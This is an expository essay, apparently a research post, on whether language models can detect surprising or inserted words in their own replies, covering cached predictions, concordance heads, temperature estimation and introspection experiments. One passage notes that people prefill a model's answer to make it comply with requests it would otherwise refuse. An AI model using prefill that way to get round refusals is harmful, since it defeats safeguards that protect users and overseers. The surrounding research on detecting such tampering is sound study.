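With a bare question, the probability of "yes" rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a summary of janus's argument and the abstract of Lindsey's paper, it rose from 0.8% to 39.9%. The model could also partly identify the concept from a list, and random patterns of the same size had almost no effect. So computation at later positions can use information from the cache that the tokens alone would not supply.

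These results are far from showing that a model can recover its surprise. The researchers injected a strong pattern across 22 layers, and a concept like "death" is not a prediction of the next token. Prompting also had inconsistent effects. In Llama 3.3 70B, a larger open model, the same document lowered detection accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

### Concordance heads

Lindsey proposes how the comparison in step 5 might work. An attention layer contains many heads that run in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values, so heads can specialise in different tasks.

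Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found two such specialisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They asked it yes-or-no questions about whether a banana is yellow or red. They expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and then check it against the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of that. Instead, some heads attended from the colour word back to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they clashed. The researchers called these concordance heads and discordance heads.

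A feature is a direction in a model's state that stands for something, such as "yellow". A head's attention score is the product of a query and a key, each a linear function of a state. The score is therefore a sum of contributions, one for each pairing of a feature in the query's state with a feature in the key's state. The pair yellow and banana raised the score in the concordance heads and lowered it in the discordance heads, while red and banana did the opposite. A concordance head that attends to "banana" then adds a signal meaning roughly "plausible property" to the state at the colour word, while a discordance head adds one meaning "discordant statement".

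To check this, Kamath and colleagues replaced some of the "yellow" with "red" in the queries alone, and the model's answer changed from "yes" to "no". Scaling up the output of a single head was enough to flip an answer, although turning a "no" into a "yes" took more scaling than the reverse. The same heads also checked sums. For "18+5=23?", they attended from 23 to 5, apparently because a feature for numbers five apart matched the 5, and again the model did not seem to have computed the answer first.

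Lindsey suggests that such heads could also compare a model's output with its earlier intention. The query would represent the word that appeared, and the key would represent the word the network had been about to produce. If the state at position 2 pointed to "right" but "wrong" appeared at position 3, the concordance heads would attend weakly and the discordance heads strongly.

Lindsey presents this as a conjecture. In the banana question both words are in the text, but here the head would have to match a word against a prediction that never appeared in the text. Kamath and colleagues say more work is needed to find out what kinds of properties the heads can check.

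A matching head would also supply only part of the surprise. In terms of logits, the surprise of a token *x* is

$$s(x) = \frac{\ln \sum_j e^{l_j} - l_x}{\ln 2}$$

At best, a head that matches the token C against the stored prediction retrieves C's logit, which is 1.10 in the four-token example. But if the other three logits had been 6, 5 and 4, a logit of 1.10 would have meant a surprise of 7.7 bits instead of 2.74. Some other part of the network would have to supply the first term, the overall level of the scores. In *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, a probe (a simple readout trained on internal states) also recovers the logit, one position later.

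Lindsey's evidence for the comparison is an experiment in which adding a word's pattern to earlier states made Claude more likely to accept that word as intended. kindgracekind finds this unsatisfying because the added pattern might change what the model later reports without having played any part in the original comparison. kindgracekind's post proposes tests that leave the model's internals alone, such as generating a passage, putting extra spaces in front of it, and checking whether the model gets worse at spotting inserted words.

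That test is flawed because the network recomputes its predictions for the shifted text. A few spaces would probably change them very little, so a model that relied on stored predictions would still have them to compare with and might do just as well as before.

### Why training could reward the comparison

During pretraining, a network benefits from tracking how surprising recent tokens were, because this helps it predict the next one. One misspelled word in a forum post makes further misspellings more likely. A long run of easily predicted tokens suggests a standard form or a famous quotation, so the network can be confident about what comes next. Lindsey makes the same point in terms of entropy, since the likelihood of recent tokens is evidence about how uncertain the next one is.

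Training can also shape the earlier position to make this easier. The prediction for position 4 depends partly on keys and values from position 2, so when that prediction is poor, training adjusts the weights that produced those keys and values too. Without this stored information, the layers at position 3 would have to repeat position 2's work of predicting the token at position 3, while also predicting position 4.

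Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs that networks do respond to surprise, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B. They tested both the base model, which has had only pretraining, and the version trained to act as an assistant. They fixed a context, appended a token from a chosen rank in the model's distribution, and measured the entropy of the next prediction. Since the average surprise of tokens drawn at temperature 1 equals the entropy *H*, they measured each token's surprise *S* against that expectation:

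$$\text{relative excess surprise} = \frac{S - H}{H}$$

In the four-token example, with an entropy of 1.65 bits, this comes to −0.39 for A, 0.05 for B, 0.66 for C and 1.62 for D. The relative change in entropy from one prediction to the next was approximately a linear function of this quantity:

$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a \cdot \frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

The slope *a* was similar for the base model reading web text, the assistant model reading web text, and the assistant model starting a reply in a chat. In all three, a token more surprising than expected made the next prediction less certain. The constant *β* was close to zero for web text but strongly negative in the chat, where entropy dropped even after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

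They also found patterns in the internal states that tracked the surprise of the incoming token. Pushing the states towards the high-surprise patterns raised the entropy of the output, and pushing them towards the low-surprise patterns lowered it. Patterns taken from the base model had the same effect. The network represents entropy as well, but pushing on one such set of patterns, across a range of 0.93 nats, moved the output entropy by only about 0.04. (A nat is the unit of surprise with natural logarithms, and equals 1.44 bits.)

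This is good evidence that the network computes something like surprise and uses it in prediction, and that pretraining alone can produce this computation. It doesn't show that the surprise value comes from the stored prediction, because the layers could have recomputed it from the text. Asvin G. and Lindsey leave open how the surprise patterns influence the entropy.

Later training might also reward a model for comparing words with its stored predictions. People use prefill, writing the opening of a model's answer themselves, to get it to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, and Lindsey suggests that this comparison would help an assistant detect prefill. But when Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama 3.1 70B directly whether someone had written the opening of its answer, the model decided by comparing the topic of the answer with an intended topic stored at the tokens of the user's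 question. Its surprise patterns played no measurable part.

Surprise can also affect the text without the model mentioning it. Cetoli (2026, *Sleight of Word Benchmark*) replaced the word "the" throughout the replies of 19 open models. The tokens that followed became more surprising in every model, but the models mentioned the substitution in fewer than one reply in a thousand.

### What the next position cannot read

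Later positions can't read what the last layer adds. Attention in that layer reads keys and values computed from the state that entered it, so whatever the layer adds at position 2 never reaches position 3. kindgracekind lists the final scoring step and the sampler as inaccessible too. In practice the comparison has to use an even earlier version of the prediction, because the model needs some layers afterwards to act on the result.

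The last few layers can greatly change a prediction. In the injection tests, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied the model's final scoring step to the states at each layer. The probability of "yes" came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62, then the last two or three layers cut it sharply, to 39.9% when the prompt included janus's argument. If a later position computed surprise from the prediction at layer 60, the result would be almost zero for "yes" and extremely high for "no", even though the sampler was more likely to pick "no".

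The stored state is also compressed, which kindgracekind lists as another limit. In Llama 3.1 70B, a state is a list of 8,192 numbers, but each layer caches only 1,024 numbers of keys and 1,024 of values for it, and attention also uses these for everything else it does. The loss may be acceptable for the most likely tokens, since earlier work cited by Lombardo and colleagues found that 3% to 6% of a state's dimensions are enough to recover the prediction about as well as a full map does. It is much more doubtful that the probabilities of very unlikely tokens could be recovered, because a lens can match the final distribution closely while getting those probabilities wrong.

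The stored prediction doesn't include the sampler settings, so a model that read it perfectly could recover the right surprise for C but not how likely the sampler had been to pick C.

### Surprise and chance

A high surprise can be ordinary, as with the 200 adjectives earlier. If 1,000 first names would suit a new character in a story equally well, whichever one appears has a surprise of about 10 bits. The entropy is also about 10 bits, so the relative excess surprise is zero, and none of the names is a mistake.

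At the other extreme, suppose the leading token has a probability of 0.95, and so a surprise of only 0.07 bits, at each of 1,000 positions. A sampler at temperature 1 would pick it about 950 times. Each of the 1,000 choices used a random number, so a model that took high surprise as the sign of a random draw would miss about 950 of them.

| Token | Probability | Surprise | Entropy | Relative excess surprise |
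|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 1,000 equally likely names | 0.001 | 9.97 bits | 9.97 bits | 0 |
| D in the four-token example | 0.05 | 4.32 bits | 1.65 bits | 1.62 |
| A word at 5% when another has 95% | 0.05 | 4.32 bits | 0.29 bits | 14.1 |
| The word at 95% | 0.95 | 0.07 bits | 0.29 bits | −0.74 |

Relative excess surprise is the better guide to whether a word looks out of place. D and the word at 5% have the same surprise, but the second is far more at odds with the prediction, because the network gave nearly all the probability to another word. Even so, this measure can't establish whether the word was sampled by chance, since the sampler picks that 5% word about once in twenty tries at temperature 1, and a person could also have typed it.

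### How likely is it that someone inserted the word?

Surprise can still be evidence that a word came from outside the model. The strength of this evidence depends on how often people alter replies and how they choose the words.

Suppose someone alters one reply in 100 by replacing the word at a known place with a word picked evenly from a list of 10,000. Let *r* be the share of altered replies, *u* the chance that the person picks this particular word, and *p* the chance that the sampler would have picked it. Bayes' rule then gives

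$$P(\text{inserted}) = \frac{r\,u}{r\,u + (1-r)\,p}$$

Here *r* is 0.01 and *u* is 0.0001, so the numerator is one in a million. If the model gave the word a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the sampler used the model's probabilities unchanged, the second term in the denominator is 9.9 in a million. The chance of insertion is then 1/10.9, or about 9%. If the model gave the word a probability of 1 in 10 million instead, the chance of insertion is about 91%.

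| Probability the model gave the word | Surprise | Chance that someone inserted it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 bits | 9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 19.9 bits | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 23.3 bits | 91% |

Each extra bit of surprise doubles the odds that a word was inserted. But a word to which the model gave a probability of 1 in 100,000 is still about ten times as likely to have come from the sampler as from the person, because tampering is rare here and the person had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing that word.

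Compression of the stored state matters a lot in this range. A model might easily tell that a word was not among its leading candidates, but to get from 9% to 91% it has to distinguish a probability of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in 10 million. Both are far into the tail of the distribution, the part that the cached keys and values are least likely to preserve.

The chance that a word was inserted also depends on the assumptions. If the person could have changed any one of 200 words in the reply, the chance for a word with a model probability of 1 in 10 million falls from 91% to about 5%, provided the other words look ordinary. If the place is known but the person picks from ten sensible alternatives instead of 10,000 random words, *u* is 0.1, and a word with a model probability of 0.01 has a 9% chance of having been inserted, so 6.6 bits of surprise now give the same chance that 16.6 bits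 gave before.

Sampler settings can change the answer even more. At temperature 0.5, the sampler's chance of picking the 1-in-100,000 word drops to about 1 in 3.7 billion if the leading candidates have the probabilities from the four-token example. The chance that someone inserted the word then rises from 9% to over 99.9%. If a nucleus cut excludes the word, *p* is zero, and a model with information about the cut could assign an insertion a probability near 1. The remaining doubt would come from things like a faulty sampler or an error in reading the stored prediction.

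The stored prediction doesn't show whether such a cut was applied, so a model would have to learn this from the prompt or guess. If it assigned a 50% probability to the cut, the chance of insertion would be only about 17%. For that chance to reach 91%, it would have to assign a 99% probability to the cut.

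## The case that a model only reads its own text as an outsider would

Even a reader who has never heard of tokens can spot some insertions. Suppose a model writes "You're very smart! You're absolutely" and someone else continues with "wrong abt evrything u have said". The reader can tell from the misspellings and the switch from compliment to insult that a second writer took over. Grace Kind calls this speaker detection. It needs only the words in the text, and it would work just as well on two human writers.

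A model's apparent knowledge of its own sampling may be an inference from the text in its context and what it learned in training about how such text is produced. Another model or a person could make the same inference. Someone who takes this view can accept that the stored prediction exists and still doubt that it affects models' answers.

### Changes of speaker

Pretraining rewards a network for detecting a change of speaker. A web page may contain a blog post followed by comments from strangers, and a network that detects where the comments begin can better predict their spelling, tone and opinions.

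With enough text, assistant models can also do this on request. *Better Call Claude* (Römisch, Gorovaia and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on passages from Reddit discussions. The models were instructed to mark each place where the author changed between one sentence and the next, ignoring the topic and looking at things like punctuation, rare words and misspellings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, scored 0.86 on easy passages, 0.84 on medium ones and 0.66 on hard ones. A perfect score is 1, and placing three marks at random gets 0.49. GPT-4o scored between 0.51 and 0.56. Claude's main fault was marking too many changes.

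Shorter insertions are harder to spot. *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B, a small open model, works well on whole paragraphs but poorly on single sentences. If someone changes "right" to "wrong", a reader has only one changed word to go on, and it is spelled correctly.

Speaker detection also can't distinguish an unlucky sample from inserted text, and a careful forger can insert a whole paragraph without visibly changing the style.

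A model might recognize its own text better than an outsider could if it knew its own style. Ackerman and Panickssery showed Llama3-8B-Instruct pairs of texts and asked which one it had written (*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, 2025). It did well at first, partly because its own texts tended to be longer. When they trimmed all the texts to one length, the model could still tell its writing from a person's, but mostly not from another model's. The base version, which had only been pretrained, failed. Ackerman and Panickssery think the assistant version learned in later training what its own writing looks like.

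They also checked whether the model relied on perplexity, a measure of average surprise. Perplexity would have been a good clue, because the model's own texts scored much lower than human ones. This measure was available to the model, which apparently made little use of it. The correlation between perplexity and the model's answers was never above 0.16 and was often in the wrong direction. In most comparisons, the model would have done better by choosing the less surprising text.

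### Estimating temperature from a text

Asking a model to report its sampling temperature is a cleaner test than asking whether it wrote a text, because the network never receives the temperature. The sampler applies it after the network has computed its output, so a correct report has to come from the text, the prompt or luck.

Someone with the text and the model's logits can estimate the temperature quite well. In the four-token example, suppose the temperature was either 0.5 or 2 and the reader sees one token.

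| Token seen | Probability at temperature 0.5 | Probability at temperature 2 | What the token favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.685 | 0.379 | 0.5, by 1.8 to 1 |
| B | 0.247 | 0.294 | 2, by 1.2 to 1 |
| C | 0.062 | 0.208 | 2, by 3.4 to 1 |
| D | 0.007 | 0.120 | 2, by 17.5 to 1 |

D is strong evidence for the higher temperature, but it is rare at either temperature. A is common and favours the lower temperature by less than 2 to 1. If the two temperatures were equally likely beforehand, the best rule would be to guess 0.5 after A and 2 after anything else, which would be right 65% of the time.

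The odds multiply with each token, so a longer text gives much stronger evidence. If every position had these four probabilities, reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 for the correct setting would take an average of about 26 tokens at temperature 0.5 and about 16 at temperature 2.

When the temperature could be anything, the usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the observed text most probable. Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, works this out. Let $l_{t,j}$ be the logit of token *j* at position *t*, and let $x_t$ be the token that appeared there. The logarithm of the text's probability at temperature *T* is

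$$\ln L(T) = \sum_t \left[\frac{l_{t,x_t}}{T} - \ln \sum_j e^{l_{t,j}/T}\right]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to *T* to zero gives

$$\sum_t l_{t,x_t} = \sum_t \sum_j p_{t,j}(\hat T)\, l_{t,j}$$

where $p_{t,j}(\hat T)$ is the probability of token *j* at the estimated temperature $\hat T$. The left side adds up the logits of the tokens that appeared. The right side is the total that a sampler at temperature $\hat T$ would produce on average.

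In the four-token example, the average logit of a drawn token is 2.09 at temperature 0.5, 1.85 at temperature 1 and 1.63 at temperature 2. A ten-token text with seven As, two Bs and one C has an average of 2.08, which gives a temperature estimate of 0.51. With four As, three Bs, two Cs and one D, the average drops to 1.68 and the estimate rises to about 1.7. Changing three of the ten tokens can therefore move the estimate across almost the whole usual range. At a true temperature of 1, the typical error would be about 0.37 with 20 tokens and 0.12 with 200.

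Mikhaylovskiy tried the method on small and medium-sized open models, with ten texts of 200 tokens at each of 25 temperatures from 0.001 to 2.401. For most models the estimates came close to the true setting, but they were wrong at both ends of the temperature range. Very low temperatures all tend to produce the same text, so the text can't be used to distinguish them. Mikhaylovskiy has no explanation yet for the errors at high temperatures.

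A model can estimate the sampling temperature of text that another model wrote. Qwen3-8B did this for text from the smaller Qwen3-4B about as well as a model usually does for its own text. Models did worse on text from unrelated model families, and when the small model gemma-3-1b read text from Qwen3-14B, its estimates were almost unrelated to the true temperature.

The formula also gives a temperature for text that people wrote, where there was no sampler. Using Qwen3-14B as the reader, Mikhaylovskiy got average temperatures of 0.92 for Python code, 1.10 for jokes, and close to 1 for film reviews and poetry. An estimated temperature measures how surprising a text is to a particular model, so it can't establish that anyone drew the words at random.

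### Asking a model for its temperature

In an early test, a forum user called Lovre had the June 2023 version of GPT-4 write 200 stories, each at a random temperature between 0.5 and 1.5. Instead of putting the model's logits into a formula, Lovre then asked it in words to guess the temperature of each story. The guesses had a correlation of about 0.62 with the true temperatures. When two stories had different temperatures, GPT-4 gave the higher guess to the one written at the higher temperature 73% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. This rose to 83% when the temperatures were more than 0.3 apart.

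Lovre left out temperatures below 0.5 because the stories all resembled the one at temperature 0, and those above 1.5 because GPT-4 often lapsed into gibberish, which would have made the task too easy. Lovre wanted to test people on the same stories but never did, so the test shows that the stories contained a signal but not whether GPT-4 was any better than people at reading it.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Gemini Pro 1.0, an early Google model, to estimate its sampling temperature. It usually denied having one, and some replies confused it with body temperature. So they asked it to write a short sentence about elephants, reflect on whether the sentence suggested a high or low temperature, and end with HIGH or LOW. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered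 LOW. At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered HIGH.

Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection. They define introspection as a model correctly describing something inside it that helped cause the description. Here the temperature affected the style of the sentence, and the model reasoned from that style to its answer. They acknowledge that the model has no direct access to the temperature setting and infers it from the text in its context. They also include some mistakes, such as a high-temperature reply that claimed all montane African elephants prefer the "grassland ecobiome" and then answered LOW, but they did not try to measure accuracy.

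One-word answers can mislead because the sampler draws them at the same temperature as the sentence. Suppose the text gives no clue to the temperature and the network always assigns 30% probability to HIGH and 70% to LOW. The sampler would then pick HIGH 16% of the time at temperature 0.5 and 40% of the time at temperature 2. HIGH answers would become more common as the temperature rose, even though the model had not detected the temperature. If the network assigned 70% to HIGH instead, the trend would reverse, from 84% at temperature 0.5 to 60% at temperature 2. Lovre avoided this problem by sampling every guess at temperature 1.

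A prefill can also break the link between temperature and report. In *Raising the Bar for LLM Introspection* (Kind, 2025), the model runs at a high temperature, but its turn is prefilled with a dull sentence about the largest land animals and a paragraph judging that sentence. The model then reports a LOW temperature, which fits the text but is wrong about the actual setting.

### Testing for an advantage over other readers

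In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model has any information about its temperature that another reader lacks. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash because the Gemini models from the earlier work were no longer available.

They first repeated the elephant task with prompts that asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" one, or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from World of Warcraft). They ran each of the nine prompts three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. All four models nearly always answered HIGH after a request for a crazy sentence and LOW after a request for a factual one, whatever the temperature. Three of the four also answered HIGH more often for unicorns and murlocs than for elephants. The models seem to have judged how imaginative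 the sentence was, which depended mostly on the request.

The second study kept only the sentences written at 0.5 or below and at 1.5 or above. Each model then judged sentences that it or another model had written, given the sentence and a description of the request. This allowed three comparisons:

- In self-reflection, the model that wrote the sentence judged it in the same reply.
- In within-model prediction, the same model judged the sentence in a new conversation, as if someone else had written it.
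- In across-model prediction, a different model judged it.

If a model had a private record of its temperature, it should have been most accurate in self-reflection. But accuracy was no better than chance, and self-reflection did no better than prediction by another model.

This is good evidence that these models can't reliably report their temperature from a sentence. It is weaker evidence about private access, because every reader scored about 50%, which would make a small advantage for the writer hard to see. The design also pushes scores towards 50%, because the two temperature ranges contain the same number of settings. A model that always answers HIGH to crazy sentences and LOW to factual ones will be right about half the time on both kinds of sentence.

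A model that writes a sentence and judges it in one reply should also have had more evidence than the other readers, who saw only the sentence and the description of the request. Its paragraph of reflection comes from the same sampler, so at a high temperature the reflection may become garbled, as several of Gemini's did.

### Why stories and single sentences could differ

Lovre found a clear signal and Song and colleagues found none, but their temperature tests had little in common. The most obvious difference is the length of the text. Suppose that at every position one token has a probability of 99.9% and a single rival has the remaining 0.1%. A sampler at temperature 0.5 picks the rival about once in a million tokens, and one at temperature 1.5 picks it about once in a hundred. A ten-token sentence would then come out the same at both settings about nine times in ten. A 500-token story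 at temperature 1.5 would contain about five rivals on average, and at least one 99% of the time.

The shape of the tail also matters. If the remaining 0.1% of probability is spread evenly over 100,000 tokens, a sampler at temperature 1.5 picks something other than the favourite almost a third of the time. Even a single sentence would then be incoherent, much as Gemini Pro 1.0's sentences were. So whether a given temperature visibly damages a model's sentences depends on how the model distributes its small probabilities and whether the sampler cuts off the tail.

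The tests also differed in what made the style vary. Lovre changed only the temperature, so any difference in style was either chance or a clue to the temperature. Song and colleagues deliberately added style differences unrelated to temperature, which makes theirs a harder test, and a better one of whether a model can separate the sampler's effect from the prompt's.

The scoring also differed. If GPT-4 had guessed 0.6 for every cool story and 0.9 for every hot one, it would have ordered every pair correctly. But with a cutoff of 1 between LOW and HIGH, the same guesses would all count as LOW, and half would be wrong.

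It would help to give long stories to several readers under the same rules, using open or older models that still accept a custom temperature.

### What should count as introspection

Comșa and Shanahan agree with their critics that the sampling temperature affects the text and that the model judges that text to report the temperature. They disagree about whether to call this introspection.

Song and colleagues object to Comșa and Shanahan's definition of introspection with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the reading when they wake. If the person then correctly says they have a fever, the report meets the definition, because it is accurate and their internal state caused it. But anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues propose that an AI introspects only if it gets information about its internal states by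 a process more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Their reason is that people want models to introspect so that they can learn things they could not easily find out from the outside. A model that judges its own sentence as any reader would does not provide such information.

Comșa and Shanahan also have a reasonable case for defining introspection without requiring privileged access. Many philosophers doubt that people have immediate, privileged access to their own minds, and think we often work out our own states as we do other people's, by applying a theory of mind to what we say and do. Requiring such access might rule out much of what passes for introspection in humans. Their definition still excludes a good deal. For example, when Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then said it had read the poem aloud several times and revised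 it, they rejected the report as mimicry because nothing of the kind had happened.

They also point out that a model could do the judging in hidden reasoning that the user never sees. It could write several answers, compare them, and report that it is unsure because the answers disagree. This might be useful even if an outsider could do the same by asking the question several times. Song and colleagues would say that the model had saved the outsider some work without revealing anything private.

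A third party with the model's weights could rebuild every stored prediction from the text, but would have to run the network over it again. If a model could use its stored predictions to estimate its temperature, it might do better than any outsider with the same computing budget. Under their own definition, it could then count as introspecting, even though the tokens determine everything it used.

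Kind suggests a stricter test, in which an experimenter keeps the context the same, changes the model's internal state, and checks whether a one-token answer changes to match. A report of temperature can hardly pass this test, because the network computes the same probabilities for HIGH and LOW at every temperature setting, and only the draw changes.

Zakharova makes a different objection in *Missing the Subject*. People who feel hungry cannot sensibly wonder whether the hunger is someone else's. But when a model infers a high temperature setting from a paragraph, it remains an open question whether the setting is its own. Zakharova compares this to a person who rereads a paragraph and decides that whoever wrote it was anxious. The person may be right, and may even be the writer, but the judgement would be just as good if a stranger had written the paragraph. Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective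 Awareness in Large Language Models*, likewise finds definitions of introspection too weak if they admit inferences from a model's own output, and would reserve the word for access to internal states.

*Introspection in LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes limiting introspection to a single pass of the network, because direct knowledge is hard to tell from inference once the model's tokens return as input. A commenter replied that this is a problem with measuring introspection and shouldn't decide what counts as introspection. That seems right, and it applies to surprise too. If a model correctly answers a question about an odd word, it could be using its stored prediction or rereading the text, and the answer alone would not show which.

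### Where the outsider explanation may run out

The temperature results don't rule out that a model can sometimes predict itself better than other models can. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict, without reasoning first, things such as the third word of an answer they would give or the choice they would make in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). This fits with the temperature results, because a model's word choices depend on its own weights, which it also uses to make the prediction, while the temperature is a number in another program.

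Some apparent successes at introspection may still come from reading the input. In a concept injection experiment, *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported interference with their internal states when the experimenters had only tampered with the input. When the experimenters gave Llama a separate option for input tampering, Llama's accuracy fell to near chance. The models may have noticed something odd without knowing whether it was in the text or in their own states. According to the paper, training could probably teach them the difference.

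Two of the researchers behind the temperature study have since found evidence for the opposite conclusion. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts, one at a time, into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injected thought in 54% of coherent replies and Llama in 32%, and neither reported one in any trial without an injection. The models were much worse at naming the concept, and three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple".

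In another experiment, the model's turn before the question about injected thoughts contained a word such as "Bread" instead of the usual "Ok." A model that relied on its visible text should have taken the stray word as a sign of interference, but neither model ever did so without an injection. When there was an injection, the word helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection, so detection seems to depend on something other than the visible words.

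This evidence is also limited because, at many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore rely on the layers where the two rates differed. An injected concept also disturbs the network much more than an improbable token does, since the token affects the network only through the word itself.

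## Does the model use its stored prediction or work the answer out from the text?

A model that disowns the word "wrong" after "You're absolutely" may be using its stored prediction, or it may be working out from the text that the word doesn't fit. Its answer alone doesn't show which, so researchers have looked inside the network, first for any trace that a word was unexpected and then for signs that the model uses this trace when it answers questions about its own words.

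### Reading the old score from the new state

Jacob Drori ran a quick test on Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest open models, and described it in *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*. For a chosen layer, Drori took the state $x_t$ at each position *t* and looked for a weighted sum of its numbers that would match the logit the network had given to that token one position earlier:

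$$w \cdot x_t + b \approx l_{t-1}(\text{token at } t)$$

The weights *w* and the constant *b* are the same for every token. If the sampler had just picked C in the four-token example, the correct output would be 1.10.

R-squared was above 0.6 in the second half of the layers, except for the last layer. R-squared is the share of the variation in the logits that the weighted sum accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

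At an R² of 0.6, the probe's typical error is 63% as large as it would be from guessing the average. If logits typically varied by 4 either side of their average, the probe would be off by about 2.5, which for an unlikely token is about 3.6 bits of surprise. That is accurate enough to separate expected words from strange ones. But an error of 3.6 bits changes the estimated odds that someone inserted a word by a factor of 12, so a model that relied on this signal would often misjudge the harder cases.

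Some of the fit may come from word frequency. Common tokens tend to get higher logits than rare ones wherever they appear, so a probe could do fairly well from the token's identity alone, predicting a high logit for "the" and a low one for "xylophone". The pattern across layers suggests that frequency is not the whole explanation. The state at a position starts out as a representation of the token alone, so a probe that relied on the token's identity should do about as well in the early layers as in the later ones. A cleaner check would compare the probe's output for the same word in places where the network gave it a high probability and places where it gave it a low one.

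Even a perfect probe couldn't show where the old logit came from. By the later layers, the state at position *t* has read from earlier positions many times, so the logit could have come from the stored prediction at *t* − 1, or the layers at *t* could have worked out again how well the word fits. The probe also can't show that the network uses the logit. The experiments by Asvin G. and Lindsey on Llama 3.1 70B go further on whether it does, since pushing the states towards high-surprise patterns made the next prediction less certain.

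Most other probes of this kind measure how spread out the network's prediction is, or how likely the answer is to be right, rather than how improbable the next token turned out to be. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for measuring a model's uncertainty and finds that researchers mostly test them on whether they predict a correct answer.

An informal example from mvyleteljr (2026) comes closer. mvyleteljr helped build a program that forces chosen tokens into a model's output, such as "evil" in the middle of "how can I help you". The program then runs the finished text through a copy of Llama-3.1-8B and passes the states at layer 16 through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each state with a few active features out of about 32,000. One feature fired regularly on forced tokens. Its automatic label, something about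 an invasive species, was wrong, since the feature fired mostly on garbled grammar and special characters in the autoencoder's training text. The feature may therefore respond to anything that looks out of place. The choice of layer 16 was also arbitrary.

### Forcing a word into the reply

The most direct evidence that models use their earlier states comes from an experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Jack Lindsey showed a model a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and told it to reply with the first word that came to mind. Lindsey then prefilled the model's reply with a random word, such as "bread". The user's next message was "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models typically replied that it was an accident.

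Lindsey then repeated the conversation with the same text, but added a pattern for "bread" to the model's states while it processed the sentence about the clock. To get the pattern, Lindsey recorded the state just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average state for 100 other words. With the pattern added, Claude Opus 4.1, the newest model in the study, was more likely to say that it had meant to write "bread".

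Lindsey ran this on 50 random pairs of a sentence and a word. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the model in each reply claimed it had intended the word or disowned it. The apology rate is the share of replies that disowned the word. Lindsey did not count a reply as an apology if the model first claimed the word and then backed away.

The design had several controls:

- In some runs Lindsey injected nothing.
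- In others the pattern stood for a different random word, to check whether any disturbance would make the model more accepting.
- Lindsey also injected the matching pattern after the forced word, on the question "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"
- Separately, the model had to copy out the sentence while the pattern was present, to check that the injection had not simply overwritten it.

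Injecting the matching pattern before the forced word lowered the apology rate, but only in a certain range of layers. The effect was strongest slightly past the middle of the network. Injecting the pattern after the word had no similar effect. In one example, Opus 4.1 gave an invented reason why "bread" had come to mind, then described the reason as odd and backed away from it. In another, the invented reason was plausible enough that the model did not back away from it.

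Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest drop in apologies. Many of the other Claude models showed some drop, but small drops are hard to interpret because Lindsey compared models by their largest reduction across all layers and all five injection strengths. Suppose a model apologized for the word 90% of the time regardless of the injection, and Lindsey tested 10 layers at 5 strengths, with 50 replies per combination. The lowest of the 50 measured rates would be near 80% by chance alone. Lindsey partly offset this by measuring each reduction from whichever control had the lower apology rate.

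The sampler did not choose the word in any of these runs. But a model that read its stored prediction perfectly would also disown "bread" if the sampler had drawn it with a probability of 1 in 100,000.

### Why a changed answer points to earlier states

The text is the same in the runs with and without the injection, so when the model's answer changes, something in its cached states must have caused the change.

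Suppose that after the sentence about the clock, the network gives "bread" a probability of 1 in 100,000, a surprise of 16.6 bits. The pattern is injected on the words of that sentence, and the position just before the reply attends to those words, so its prediction shifts. "Bread" might now have a probability of 1 in 20, a surprise of 4.3 bits. When "bread" appears, it roughly matches the stored prediction. Lindsey suggests that concordance heads compare the word with that prediction.

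Alternatively, when answering the question, the model may attend directly to the sentence about the clock. The cached states there now contain the pattern for "bread", so "bread" looks like a natural response to that line. The model would then be working out afresh what it would have said, from a sentence whose cached states the experimenter has altered, without using its stored prediction. Lindsey acknowledges a range of possibilities between these two explanations, since a model can attend to anything from an early representation of the words to a late representation of what it was about to say.

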